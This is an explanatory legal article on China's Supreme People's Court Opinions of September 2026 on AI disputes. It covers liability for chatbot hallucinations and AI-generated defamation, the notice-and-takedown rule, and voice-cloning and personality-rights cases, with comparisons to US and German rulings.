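# China's first judicial rules for AI disputes: the Supreme People's Court Opinions of September 2026

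## What the court issued, and why it acted before China had an AI law

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (Fa Fa 〔2026〕 No. 10), which took effect the same day. In 24 articles, the court instructs lower courts on how to apply existing law when people sue over AI, for example over a cloned voice, a false accusation made up by a chatbot, or a crash in a car with driver assistance switched on. The Opinions create no new law, and China has no general AI statute for the court to interpret.

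Liu (2026) reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the court, told the press conference the document was the first set of rules for judging AI disputes from a national supreme court. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court had issued its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covers the software that judges use. The 2026 document is the court's first on the AI disputes that litigants bring.

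### Guidance, not law

The Supreme People's Court sits above three tiers of local courts: high courts in the provinces, intermediate courts in the cities, and basic courts in the districts and counties. It decides some cases itself, but exerts much of its influence by issuing several grades of written guidance to these courts.

Statutes rank highest. The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its standing committee passes them, and they bind every court. The Supreme People's Court issues judicial interpretations, which settle how to apply a statute. These have the force of law, are meant to last, and have document numbers beginning with *Fa Shi*, roughly "court, interpretation". Guiding cases are decided cases that the court has selected and published under a formal procedure, and judges are supposed to follow their reasoning in similar disputes. Chinese courts also publish "typical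 cases", which National Law Review describes as educational examples that are authoritative but not binding.

"Opinions" (*yijian*) fit none of these descriptions. The legal scholar Susan Finder, on her blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026), classes them as policy documents, and the prefix *Fa Fa* ("court, issued") identifies this document as one. The lawyer Sarah Zhao makes the same distinction in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, writing that such documents guide courts in applying statutes such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, and carry "significant practical authority".

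Under the court's general rules on writing judgments, a judge cannot use the Opinions as the legal basis for a decision. Rules from 2009 require judges in civil cases to cite statutes and judicial interpretations as that basis, along with certain regulations. Judges may use other official documents to support their reasoning if they find them lawful and valid. Guidance from 2018 allows the same use of guiding cases and the court's own adjudication documents. So a judge who finds a chatbot company careless would cite Article 1165 of the Civil Code in the line that introduces the order. The judge could cite Article 3 of the Opinions, which lists factors for judging carelessness, only earlier, when explaining how the facts led to that result.

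The difference between the two is smaller in practice than on paper. A losing party who thinks the judge ignored the Opinions has to argue that the judge misread the Code. But the appeal judges will also have read the Opinions, which come from China's highest court, so a district judge has little reason to depart from them without a good explanation.

### Five parts and three principles

The Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the release that accompanied the text, divides the 24 articles as follows.

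| Part | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | Guiding ideology and basic principles |
| 2 | 3–11 | Civil wrongs: the basis of liability, personality rights, personal information, consumers, providers of generative AI, AI products, self-driving and driver assistance |
| 3 | 12–16 | Intellectual property: infringement, open-source software, patents, technology contracts, use of data |
| 4 | 17–20 | Fact-finding and evidence, misuse of AI in litigation, crimes committed with AI |
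| 5 | 21–24 | Preventing disputes, guidance to lower courts, cooperation with other bodies and with foreign courts |

The preamble cites eight statutes as the legal basis: the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Copyright Law, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the Consumer Rights Protection Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Civil Procedure Law. Article 3 adds two more, on product quality and road traffic safety. Nearly all of them predate the chatbots that judges must now apply them to. The court describes its method as making full use of the law already in force. In *规则转译*, a Legal Daily article of 30 September 2026, the economic-law scholar Sun Haoliang calls this a "translation" of existing rules into new settings.

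Article 1 names Xi Jinping Thought, including its strand on the rule of law, as the guiding ideology and gives equal weight to development and security. Chinese official documents customarily open this way, and the article will not decide any lawsuit. Article 2 is more useful to judges because they can draw arguments from its three principles when a statute leaves room for interpretation.

Under the first principle, people first, courts should guard against algorithmic discrimination and protect a person's right to know and to choose when a machine makes decisions about them. The second, support for innovation, calls for an "inclusive and prudent" attitude and an environment that tolerates failure. Under this principle, courts should also act against monopolies and unfair practices that rely on AI, and protect smaller firms on equal terms.

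The third principle, the safety floor, contains the most concrete instruction in Article 2. Judges should determine liability based on the actual harm and the nature and size of the risk in the particular use. They should also distinguish general-purpose from specialised models, and open-source from closed ones, according to how the models work, how far their risks spread and how much control anyone has over them. In criminal cases, the court wants judges to be severe with people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes, and cautious when dealing with innovative conduct in research and application.

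Article 2 does not rank the principles, though they can conflict. A small firm that releases a useful model that leaks data can appeal to the second, while a person harmed by the leak can appeal to the first and third. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, otherwise welcomes the document but thinks the working rules still lack detail here. *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (Fang, 2026) argues that courts need a more usable standard for finding fault and a clearer boundary for the exemptions available to open and closed models.

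### Who can be liable, and on what footing

The Opinions divide responsibility among three roles. Developers build AI systems, providers offer them to others as a service, and users use them. A company that trains a language model and runs a public chatbot on it is both a developer and a provider. A shopkeeper who uses that chatbot to write an advertisement is a user. The AI system itself is never a defendant and, as Zhao points out, responsibility stays with the people and organisations around it, who are not excused just because a machine produced the harmful content.

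Chinese tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, then asks on what footing a defendant answers for harm. There are three:

- Under fault liability (Civil Code, Article 1165, first paragraph) the injured person must show that the defendant was at fault. For example, a singer who sues over a fake video has to show that its maker acted wrongfully or carelessly.
- Under presumed-fault liability the defendant is liable unless it shows that it was not at fault. A company whose handling of personal data harms someone is in this position under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law.
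- Under no-fault liability the defendant pays whether or not there was fault. A carmaker answers in this way to a passenger whom defective brakes have injured, however careful its engineers were.

The second and third apply only where a law provides for them, and Article 3 confirms that fault is the default everywhere else. The basis of liability can decide an AI case before anyone hears evidence. Sun notes that the companies that run the technology hold the model parameters, training logs and operating records. An ordinary claimant who must prove fault therefore has to prove it about a system that only the other side can inspect. If the law presumes fault, the company loses unless it opens its own records.

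### From drafting group to judicial committee

The court set up a drafting group in 2025, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the judiciary's own newspaper, People's Court Daily. According to Finder, senior staff of the court's Research Office led the work, with a large contribution from the Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property. The Research Office took the lead because the subject reached well beyond that field. Finder infers the group's leaders partly from the officials on the podium in September: Zhou Jiahai and Si Yanli, head and deputy head of the Research Office, and Li Jian, head of the Third Civil Division.

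The group first reviewed policy papers and statutes on AI, the questions about AI that judges most often sent to the court's internal advice service, the rules in cases that the court had already vetted, and foreign legislation and rulings. It then asked for views from local courts, industry representatives, academics and government departments. It did not consult the general public, which Finder describes as normal for policy documents. The process was still a little lopsided, because AI companies could give the drafters their views while the people whose faces, voices and personal data the articles concern had no formal way to do so.

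The court disclosed the project in stages. In March 2026 its president, Zhang Jun, told the legislature that courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation". *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that he also promised firm action against people who use AI to infringe others' rights. In the same week Li Jian said that guiding opinions were coming. *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (MLex, 2026) reports that Li favoured a cautious, case-by-case approach in which the court would publish representative cases and draw rules from individual rulings. The better-known announcement came on 20 April, at a press conference for China's intellectual property week, where the court's leading judges in that field said they were concentrating on the draft.

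The finished draft went to the court's judicial committee, the body of senior judges that is its highest decision-making organ on questions of law. Finder explains that the court's Party Group approves some policy documents instead, and presumes that this one went to the committee because it deals with substantive law rather than broad policy. The Opinions therefore went through a procedure closer to that of a judicial interpretation than their title suggests.

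According to the newspaper, the committee read the draft article by article and endorsed it overall, but sent it back with requests for changes. The drafters added protection for the dead to Article 4 and a new Article 20 on crimes committed with AI. They also strengthened Article 17, on fact-finding. The revised version says courts "should" guide the parties through what they need to prove, and should draw on lay assessors, forensic examiners, expert assistants and the court's technical investigators when a case depends on specialist questions.

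The committee's remarks suggest how its members would resolve conflicts between the principles in Article 2. They wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and push them to take more responsibility for safety. People's Court Daily quotes the committee as saying, "Companies cannot just profit and bear no responsibility." That is a harder tone than Zhang took six months earlier, when Zhang spoke of a margin for error. The remark has no legal force, but lower judges read the newspaper, and an article by members of the drafting group on "understanding and application" of the Opinions raises the same concern.

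Finder guesses that the court chose 7 September for the release to coordinate with Xi Jinping's official visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda, but notes that no official commentary confirms this. The visit would explain only the choice of date, since work on the Opinions had begun in 2025 and the court had spoken publicly about the draft twice by April.

### Why the court did not wait for a statute

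To explain the Opinions, the court's release first cites a study session of the Party's Politburo in April 2025, at which Xi called for faster work on AI laws, policies, application standards and ethical norms. It then cites the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's programme for 2026 to 2030, which calls for rules on who owns what AI generates and on how developers, operators and users share rights and responsibilities. The Opinions address much of how rights and responsibilities are shared, but they leave a gap on ownership because the drafters could not agree on whether AI output can have copyright, or on the use of protected works in training.

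Finder also points to a standing commitment between ministries, set out in the yearly plans of a joint conference on intellectual property to which the court belongs. The 2025 and 2026 plans both assign the court, the Party's propaganda department and several regulators to work out protection rules for AI. The 2026 plan adds open-source intellectual property, and the third part of the Opinions covers open-source software. Finder thinks these bodies probably knew of the draft and commented on it, and surmises that the court also sought the views of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission.

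The court wanted to act because of political direction, but gaps in Chinese law on AI also created a practical need. Fang traces the existing rules from a State Council development plan of 2017 through regulations on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the state's term for deepfakes and similar generated media) and generative AI services. These administrative rules require companies to file their algorithms, pass security assessments and label their output, and they set out what regulators should police. They offer little guidance on whom to sue or what to prove when, for example, a chatbot damages someone's reputation. Fang complains that victims struggled both to defend their rights and to hold anyone to account.

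It is hard to say how many such people there are. In April 2026 the court reported that Chinese courts had concluded 908 cases in 2025, up 25.6 per cent on the year before. *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) makes clear that these were disputes over the ownership and trading of data. The figure would include a dispute between two companies over the sale of a customer database, but presumably not a woman's lawsuit over a cloned voice. Zhao repeats the figure correctly, but in a passage about disputes over AI-generated content, where a hurried reader could take it for a count of AI cases.

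The Beijing Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, provides better evidence of growth. Its vice-president, Zhao Changxin, said in September 2025 that its AI cases were increasing rapidly, and that most concerned who owns the copyright in AI-generated works and whether AI products infringe someone's rights. *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (Cao, 2025) reports that the court has concluded more than 245,000 lawsuits since 2018, but that total includes cases unrelated to AI. The evidence shows clearly enough that AI disputes are increasing, though neither figure measures how many there are nationwide.

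Judges were also reaching different results. In China's first lawsuit over a chatbot's "hallucination", a false statement that the system generates as if it were true, the court found the provider not liable. In a later case over an invented criminal record, the provider lost. The facts were very different, so the two rulings may well be compatible. But with no statute on the point, a judge in a third city could only guess which ruling to follow, and a company could not tell in advance how much care it had to take to avoid liability.

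A statute would have answered more of these questions with more authority, and Chinese scholars have been drafting one for years. By 2024 at least two drafts were in circulation: a scholars' proposal for an AI law and a second version of a "model" law. The journal editors who introduced Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法*, wrote that most academics wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

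That argument continued in 2026. By June the state had stepped up its research on AI legislation and was to move on to drafting, according to *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal. The essay warns against building the law around a list of dangers, arguing that such a list treats AI as a single thing and misses differences in stage of development, capability and setting of use. Article 2 of the Opinions takes a somewhat similar approach in its instruction to weigh risk use by use and model by model. China still had no dedicated AI statute when Sun was writing on 30 September 2026.

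The court could have issued a judicial interpretation instead, which judges would have been able to cite as the basis of their decisions. Finder explains that the court drafts interpretations slowly because they are meant to last, so a policy document better suited a changing subject. The drafters pointed to the early stage of the technology and the shortage of decided cases. A policy document also made it easier to stay silent where the drafters disagreed, as they did on both copyright questions. The Opinions carry less legal weight than an interpretation, however. When the legislature passes an AI law, it will override the Opinions wherever the two conflict, and until then every article depends on an older statute for its legal force.

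### How the rules reach the lower courts

Articles 21 to 24 cover the court system's own work rather than anyone's liability. They matter because the Opinions leave so many questions to later cases, and these articles set out how the courts are supposed to settle them.

Article 22 tells courts to make full use of the People's Court Case Database, a collection of cases that the Supreme People's Court has vetted and that judges consult for guidance. Judges can also submit legal questions to the Court Answers Platform, an internal advice service, and receive approved replies. The drafting group used the platform to identify the questions about AI that troubled judges most, and the database to find rules that had already worked. The drafters told the judicial committee that they would address unsettled questions first through reference cases and platform answers, then write formal provisions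 once experience allowed. The committee approved that plan, according to People's Court Daily. The next rule on training data, for example, may therefore first appear as a database entry.

A higher court can also take over a case from a lower one when major interests are at stake, when the ruling would set a rule, or when courts need a uniform reading of the law. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a summary of the Opinions published the day after their release, lists this procedure among the main tools of the fifth part. The first AI claim of its kind, if filed in a county court, could therefore be heard at first instance by an intermediate or high court, whose judgment would carry more weight and be a natural candidate for the database.

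The court wants judges to try mediation first, with help from the industry's regulators, mediation bodies and outside experts. If this works, many disputes will never reach judgment. The court also wants judges to use public hearings to show other companies what the limits are. Zhao lists cyberspace regulators, the police, prosecutors and market regulators as partners for wider coordination.

Cooperation of this kind has critics inside China. In an earlier post on Supreme People's Court Monitor, Finder discusses a scheme in Yantai where a court advises the local market regulator on its penalties against businesses. The post draws on the administrative law scholar Ma Chao, who argues that such arrangements lack full procedural rules and outside oversight, and worries about their effect on judges' neutrality. Ma was not writing about AI, but the worry applies fairly directly, because a court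 that has agreed with a regulator on how AI companies should behave may later have to decide whether that regulator fined one of them lawfully.

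## Who is liable when a chatbot invents facts about someone

In its account of the drafting, People's Court Daily contrasts China's first hallucination ruling, which the provider won, with the later ruling against a provider over an invented criminal record. The Opinions cover such cases in Article 3, which sets the general test of fault, and Article 7, which specifies when a provider is liable for what its system generates about a person.

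### Two wrong answers, two results

The Hangzhou Internet Court decided China's first tort case over a generative AI hallucination. On 29 June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it generated wrong information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it repeated the error and offered to pay 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) if the answer proved wrong. After he pasted in the university's own admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, as Song and Wu (2026) recount in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*.

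The court first considered the promised money. An AI system is not a legal person in Chinese law, so it cannot make a binding promise of its own. The company had not made one through the system either, because it had never used the system to convey offers or agreed to stand by its output. The court also saw no custom or common understanding that would justify relying on a promise generated at random.

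The judges then classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. They reasoned that such a service has no specific purpose against which to test its quality, and that its text is not normally dangerous in itself. They also thought that no-fault liability might hold the industry back, and that the provider could not foresee or control individual answers well enough to justify it.

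The user complained that he had missed a chance to apply and wasted time on checking. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the company would be liable for it only if it had breached a duty of care. The court described three such duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law forbids, warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning when the stakes are high, and take standard industry measures to make answers more accurate. This company had put warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering. The court found no fault, no proof of loss, and no causal link between the error and the user's decisions about where to apply.

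Neither side appealed. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* called the ruling a precedent, though a Chinese judgment of this kind does not bind other courts.

The second case began in September 2024, when Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his own name on Baidu's search site. On 30 September the site's "AI smart answer" feature stated that lawyer Li had received three years in prison for causing an explosion, and displayed a photograph of him in his robes beside the text. Qinghemen Publicity's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), reprinted from People's Court Daily, treats the prison sentence as pure invention. But NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), a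 Red Star News report, describes a screenshot in which the answer linked to a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang for causing an explosion. Baidu told the appeal court that its model had matched the lawyer's photograph to sources about a namesake, so the system may have confused two people.

Li sued in the court of Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area, asking it to make Baidu delete the answer, apologize publicly, and pay more than 450,000 yuan for lost work, lost business and distress. According to Legal Daily, he wanted the apology kept at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months. Baidu replied that nobody could have foreseen the error at that stage of the technology, that answers depended on what users typed, and that the principle of "technology neutrality" protected a company that only supplied a technical service. Li said he had no reason to look up his own prison sentence and had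 clicked on a search that Baidu suggested.

The court found Baidu at fault. Baidu had joined the text to the photograph, and so published a statement that plainly identified Li and lowered his standing with readers. The court distinguished an ordinary search engine's "information aggregation" from "content output", and held that a company that actively processes and publishes material has a higher duty to review it. The court found no infringement in Baidu's search suggestions, which had also linked Li's name with prison.

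Li won a written apology. Baidu had deleted the answer before the hearing, and Li had offered no evidence of financial loss or distress. By early May 2026, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court had dismissed Baidu's appeal. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as a strong sign that Chinese courts will hold providers accountable, though without imposing no-fault liability.

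### How a judge looks for fault

Both courts applied fault liability, the default that Article 3 confirms. Sun points out that this rule applies even to chatbots used in medicine or finance. The higher risk raises the standard of care the provider must meet, but the injured person still has to prove fault.

The article then lists what judges should weigh. Both rulings predate the Opinions, but their facts fit the list easily.

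| Factor in Article 3 | Hangzhou: the university | Nanjing: the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A chat with one user | A public search service |
| Autonomy | The model composed the answer with no human check | The system combined text and photograph with no human check |
| Transparency | Warnings in three places | A link to a judgment, which made the answer look reliable |
| Risk and reach | One person's time and plans | A lawyer's reputation, among anyone who ran the search |
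| Preventive measures | The usual industry techniques | Nothing that caught a false claim about a crime |
| User's ability to foresee and control harm | He could check with the university, and did | Li had followed a suggested search and could not control what others saw |

The last factor matters most when the user is the defendant. Both users here were claimants, but Baidu still tried to rely on that factor by blaming the wording of the search.

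Warnings explain much of the difference between the two results. A notice that answers may be wrong gives readers a reason to check, so it is a fair defence against a reader who relied on an answer and suffered a loss. It is a much weaker defence against someone the answer defames. Even if Li had read the warnings on Baidu's site, clients could still have believed that he had been to prison.

The other large difference is how easily the provider could have foreseen the danger. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, argues that fault should depend on control. In Xu's view, a provider cannot promise that a model will never hallucinate, but it can predict that false statements about crimes, private lives and reputations will do serious harm. It should therefore filter and check such answers as far as current technology allows, and correct mistakes quickly. Other scholars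 cited by Legal Daily would also require support from an authoritative database or several independent sources before a system connects a person with a crime.

Article 3 does not specify how much each factor counts, and Fang has a point that the standard is hard to apply. The standard also depends on what was technically possible, so the level of care expected of providers will change over time. The Nanjing court considered the early state of the technology in September 2024 when it limited Li's remedy to an apology. A provider that made the same mistake today would find that argument harder to make. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court, sees this flexibility as the main advantage of fault liability, because courts can adjust the expected level of care with each ruling as the tools improve.

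### What Article 7 requires after a complaint

Article 7 is narrower and applies when AI output infringes personality rights such as reputation or privacy, so Li could have relied on it but the Hangzhou user could not. Its heading tells judges to determine providers' liability "prudently", and the article distinguishes output the system generates by itself from output a user has maliciously induced.

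When the system generates a false statement by itself, the injured person must first notify the provider. The notice must contain preliminary evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity. A dated screenshot and something showing that the statement is false should usually be enough evidence. As Sun explains, the sender need not supply a web address, because no page exists until the model generates the text. The provider must then promptly take "necessary measures", such as stopping the system from generating the statement. If it fails to do so, it is liable for the resulting harm.

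Article 7 gives no deadline, and its wording leaves the amount of liability uncertain. It draws on Article 1195 of the Civil Code, under which an online platform that ignores a notice shares liability only for the additional harm that follows. For unprompted output, however, Article 7 refers simply to "the harm caused". A claimant can argue that this covers the damage from the first false answer onwards. A provider can reply that the court meant to adopt the platform rule with its limit, which would fit better with the instruction to be prudent. The difference could be large for someone who discovers a false answer months after it began to circulate.

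A user who maliciously induces the output, for example with prompts designed to produce a smear, is liable. The injured person can still notify the provider, which must then stop generating the content and block the prompts that produce it. If the provider fails to act, it is jointly liable with the user for the additional harm under Article 1195, so the injured person may collect that part in full from either of them.

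A case from the Guangzhou Internet Court is an example of inducement. In August 2025 a man surnamed Cao, who ran a finance account on the WeChat messaging app, gave an AI system a 1,700-character document containing supposed details of a company executive's crimes and asked for an article of at least 10,000 characters. After seven rounds he had more than 15,000 characters, including claims that the company had inflated its profits. The article drew about 11,000 views after he published it. Yangcheng Evening News reported in August 2026 that the court held Cao liable because he had supplied false material, used leading prompts, checked nothing and left off the label for AI content. The company won an apology and damages.

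Users can be liable without malice. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a video about a livestreamer's death. The defendant had asked an AI system for a script encouraging viewers to look after their health, then asked it to add material from press reports. The finished script included a claim that the streamer's team had pressed for more broadcasts after a doctor advised rest. The streamer's management agency sued for 30,000 yuan. The defendant cited the press reports as the source, but had not checked them and could not prove the statements. The court ordered an apology and some compensation. Under the Opinions, a judge could reach the same result through Article 3, since anyone who publishes a serious accusation can foresee the harm and can check the claim first.

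Article 7 does not mention developers. Suppose an online shop runs its customer chatbot on a model that another company built, and the chatbot accuses a customer of fraud. The shop is the provider, so the customer should send the notice to the shop, which can filter what its chatbot displays. Perhaps only the developer can correct the model, but the customer could recover from the developer only by proving fault under Article 3. Judges would then consider how general the model was and how much control the developer kept after handing it to the shop, following the instruction in Article 2 to divide responsibility according to risk and control.

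### A complaint from first answer to judgment

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells parents in Suzhou that Chen, a piano teacher, was convicted of theft.

- **1 October 2026.** A parent asks about local teachers and receives the false answer. Chen knows nothing about it, and the provider has had no notice.
- **5 October.** Another parent shows Chen a screenshot. Chen sends it to the provider with proof of identity and a police certificate showing no criminal record. This is a valid notice, and the provider must now act promptly.
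- **6 October.** The provider blocks the answer to that particular question.
- **20 October.** A third parent words the question differently and receives the same accusation. Chen sends a second notice, but the provider does nothing.
- **November.** Two families cancel their lessons after reading the answer, and Chen sues.

At trial the provider will rely on its quick response of 6 October. Chen will answer that blocking one question did not stop the system from generating the accusation, and that the provider ignored the second notice. Chen should win on those facts and recover damages at least for the lessons cancelled in November. Li's experience suggests that Chen should keep the families' messages and the lesson accounts, because a court will want proof of the loss.

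The dates in Li's case are less clear. According to the People's Court Daily, Li saw the false answer on 30 September 2024 and then sent Baidu a lawyer's letter. NetEase's report, citing the judgment, dates the letter to 27 September, three days before that answer. The order did not decide the case in Nanjing, where the court based liability on Baidu's own processing of the material, but it could decide a case under Article 7. If the letter came first, Baidu could argue that no one had notified it of this particular answer. Li could argue that Baidu already knew his name was appearing next to false suggestions of prison and should have prevented the next one.

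Even a successful claim can take a long time. Baidu missed the ten-day deadline for its apology, so Li had to ask the court to enforce the judgment. Li had received the apology by 22 September 2026, nearly two years after the false answer. Baidu has applied for a retrial.

### Liability without a complaint

Article 1197 of the Civil Code also makes a service provider jointly liable with a user if it knows or should know that the user is infringing someone's rights through its service and fails to act, even if no one has notified it. Lawyers call this the red-flag rule because it applies when the infringement is obvious.

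The Opinions contain no such provision. But according to People's Court Daily, the judicial committee said that courts might still apply Article 1197 to AI companies that ignore an obvious risk of infringement. The drafters' article on the Opinions also discusses this point. A provider might therefore be liable even before anyone complains.

The rule fits malicious inducement quite well. If a provider's staff can see that hundreds of users are sharing a prompt that produces fake criminal records, they know that users are doing something wrong. The rule fits hallucination less well, because Article 1197 requires an infringement by a user, and a person who asks an innocent question hasn't infringed anyone's rights. A judge would have to extend the article by analogy, or go back to Article 3 and find that the provider itself was careless.

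By either route, the dispute will be about how specific the provider's knowledge has to be. Every provider knows that its model sometimes generates false statements, so if that general knowledge were enough, notice would hardly matter. If a court required knowledge of the exact sentence, the red-flag rule would apply to almost no provider that had not already received a complaint. Xu's approach is a workable middle position. It requires a provider to take precautions for types of answer that it knows to be dangerous, such as accusations of crime, even before it hears of a particular victim. The Nanjing judgment comes close to this. Article 7 can be read as more favorable to providers, and it does not specify whether a first false answer, before any notice, can amount to fault under Article 3.

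### Why a chatbot is an awkward fit for a platform rule

According to People's Court Daily, the drafters considered AI infringement similar enough to ordinary online infringement to justify borrowing the notice rule. Zhou Jiahai of the Research Office gave a practical reason for the rule (Cheng Zijiao, 2026, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*). Output depends on training data, model parameters and prompts, and there is far too much of it for a provider to predict and review every answer. Once someone complains, however, the provider knows what to look for and can act.

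This is a good argument against making providers check everything, but a weaker one for treating them like the owner of a web forum. The victim of a lie posted on a forum can sue the user who posted it for the harm done before the forum received a notice, but there is no such person to sue when a model generates the lie in answer to an innocent question. If the provider is liable only after notice, the victim bears all the earlier harm. Xu therefore argues that the platform rule could not protect Baidu, because its system had generated a new falsehood instead of passing on someone else's.

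Deletion also works differently for forums and chatbots. A forum can remove a post and be reasonably sure that copy is gone, but a chatbot has no stored text to remove because its model composes each answer afresh from its parameters and whatever documents it retrieves. Small changes in a question can also change the answer. When someone searched for how long Li had been out of prison, Baidu's system correctly replied that there was no information about any imprisonment, but a search for the length of his sentence produced the claims about the explosion and three years in prison. Li said that problems sometimes returned after Baidu had reported them fixed.

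A provider can respond by blocking a person's name altogether, but this can also block accurate information. On 22 September 2026 a reporter asked Baidu's Wenxin assistant who lawyer Li Xiaoliang was. It replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, although it answered questions about other lawyers. Li complains that he and others with the same name have disappeared from Baidu's AI search, and he may sue again. Article 1196 of the Civil Code lets the person who wrote a post on an ordinary platform object to its removal, but a model's output has no author with a reason to object, so a cautious provider has an incentive to block too much.

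It is also unclear whether "stopping generation" means that the statement must never appear again or that the provider must make a reasonable effort to prevent it. Commenting on the Hangzhou ruling, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued that a provider breaches its duty as soon as its system generates content that the law expressly forbids, but need only take reasonable care to ensure accuracy. A specific falsehood about which the provider has received a valid notice falls somewhere between these two cases. The stricter reading would be fairer to victims, but no provider could guarantee compliance without also blocking some true statements.

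### Who bears the cost of a young technology

According to Zhao, the court said it chose fault liability because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the technology and the industry were at an early stage. Shen Weixing, who heads the Institute for Intelligent Rule of Law at Tsinghua University, said that the fear of obstructing technology caused the most argument during drafting. In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen defended the outcome by saying that companies that have done nothing wrong will not have to pay.

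The judicial committee, however, demands that companies not profit without responsibility. The Nanjing case shows how little this demand may achieve when victims cannot prove their losses. An apology costs Baidu almost nothing. Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, sees an advantage in this, because AI companies can experiment and improve without facing the large awards that some foreign courts have made. But a lawyer who loses clients because a chatbot invented a criminal record will rarely be able to name them, since people who decide against hiring a lawyer seldom explain why. If courts demand detailed proof of such losses, careless providers will pay about the same as careful ones.

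### The same dispute in the United States and Europe

The United States has no national liability standard for AI, and courts mostly apply state law. In the first American lawsuit over a ChatGPT hallucination, a radio host sued OpenAI after the chatbot falsely accused him of embezzlement. Terms.Law's *Hallucinations vs Defamation* (2025) reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, OpenAI had warned that its output could be wrong, and the host could prove neither fault nor loss. The warnings helped OpenAI even against the person the chatbot had falsely accused, whereas the Nanjing court gave Baidu no comparable protection.

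In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich has been tougher. Two Munich publishers sued Google after its AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely linked them to fraudulent schemes. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* explains that the court had to decide whether the law should treat such a summary like ordinary search results. It ruled that Google can be liable for the defamatory statements in these summaries, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The reasoning resembles the Nanjing court's distinction between aggregating information and producing content.

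EU legislation gives the victims of such statements little extra help. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows claims without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not harm to reputation. A European in Li's position would still have to sue under national law, as the Munich publishers did.

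## Cloned faces, cloned voices and digital copies of the dead

Baidu's system put a real photograph of Li Xiaoliang beside an invented conviction. Generative AI can also invent the picture, or make a familiar voice say words the person never spoke. Article 4 of the Opinions sets out when such copies infringe personality rights, the Civil Code rights in a person's name, likeness, voice, reputation and privacy. Article 8 covers court orders that can stop the infringement before a victim wins a lawsuit.

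### One recording and five companies

The voice rule in Article 4 closely follows an April 2024 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court in the country's first case over an AI-generated voice, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). A voice actor surnamed Yin had found works using the actor's voice on several well-known apps and traced it to a text-to-speech product, which reads typed text aloud.

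According to the Beijing court's 2025 collection of typical AI cases, a media company had hired Yin to record audio and owned the copyright in the recordings. It gave the audio to a software company, which ran a single recording through its AI system and sold the resulting voice on another firm's cloud service. A distributor then ordered the voice for a technology company, which offered it unaltered on its own platform.

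The media company and the software company argued that they had lawful authorisation. The court disagreed, because copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others turn the speaker's voice into an AI product. The companies needed Yin's own informed consent for that, and they did not have it.

The companies could still have won if nobody could tell whose voice it was. The court reasoned that a voice has stable and distinctive features, so people who hear it often or for long enough can identify the speaker. A synthetic voice is recognisable if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can connect it with the speaker by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. Including the relevant field helps voice actors, whose listeners may not know their names. The judges compared the two voices in the courtroom and found them highly consistent. They also noted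 that the software company had built the product from Yin's voice alone.

| Company | Part in the sale | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recordings and passed them on | Pay damages |
| Software company | Made and sold the synthetic voice | Pay damages and apologise in writing |
| Cloud company | Hosted the sale | Nothing |
| Distributor | Placed the order | Nothing |
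| Platform company | Offered the voice to its users | Apologise in writing |

The court awarded Yin 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), according to press reports at the time. The judges based the amount on the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and the number of plays. They found no fault in the cloud company, the distributor or the platform company, so none of the three owed damages. The platform company still had to apologise. Yin had asked only that company and the software company for an apology, which probably explains why the media company paid damages without apologising.

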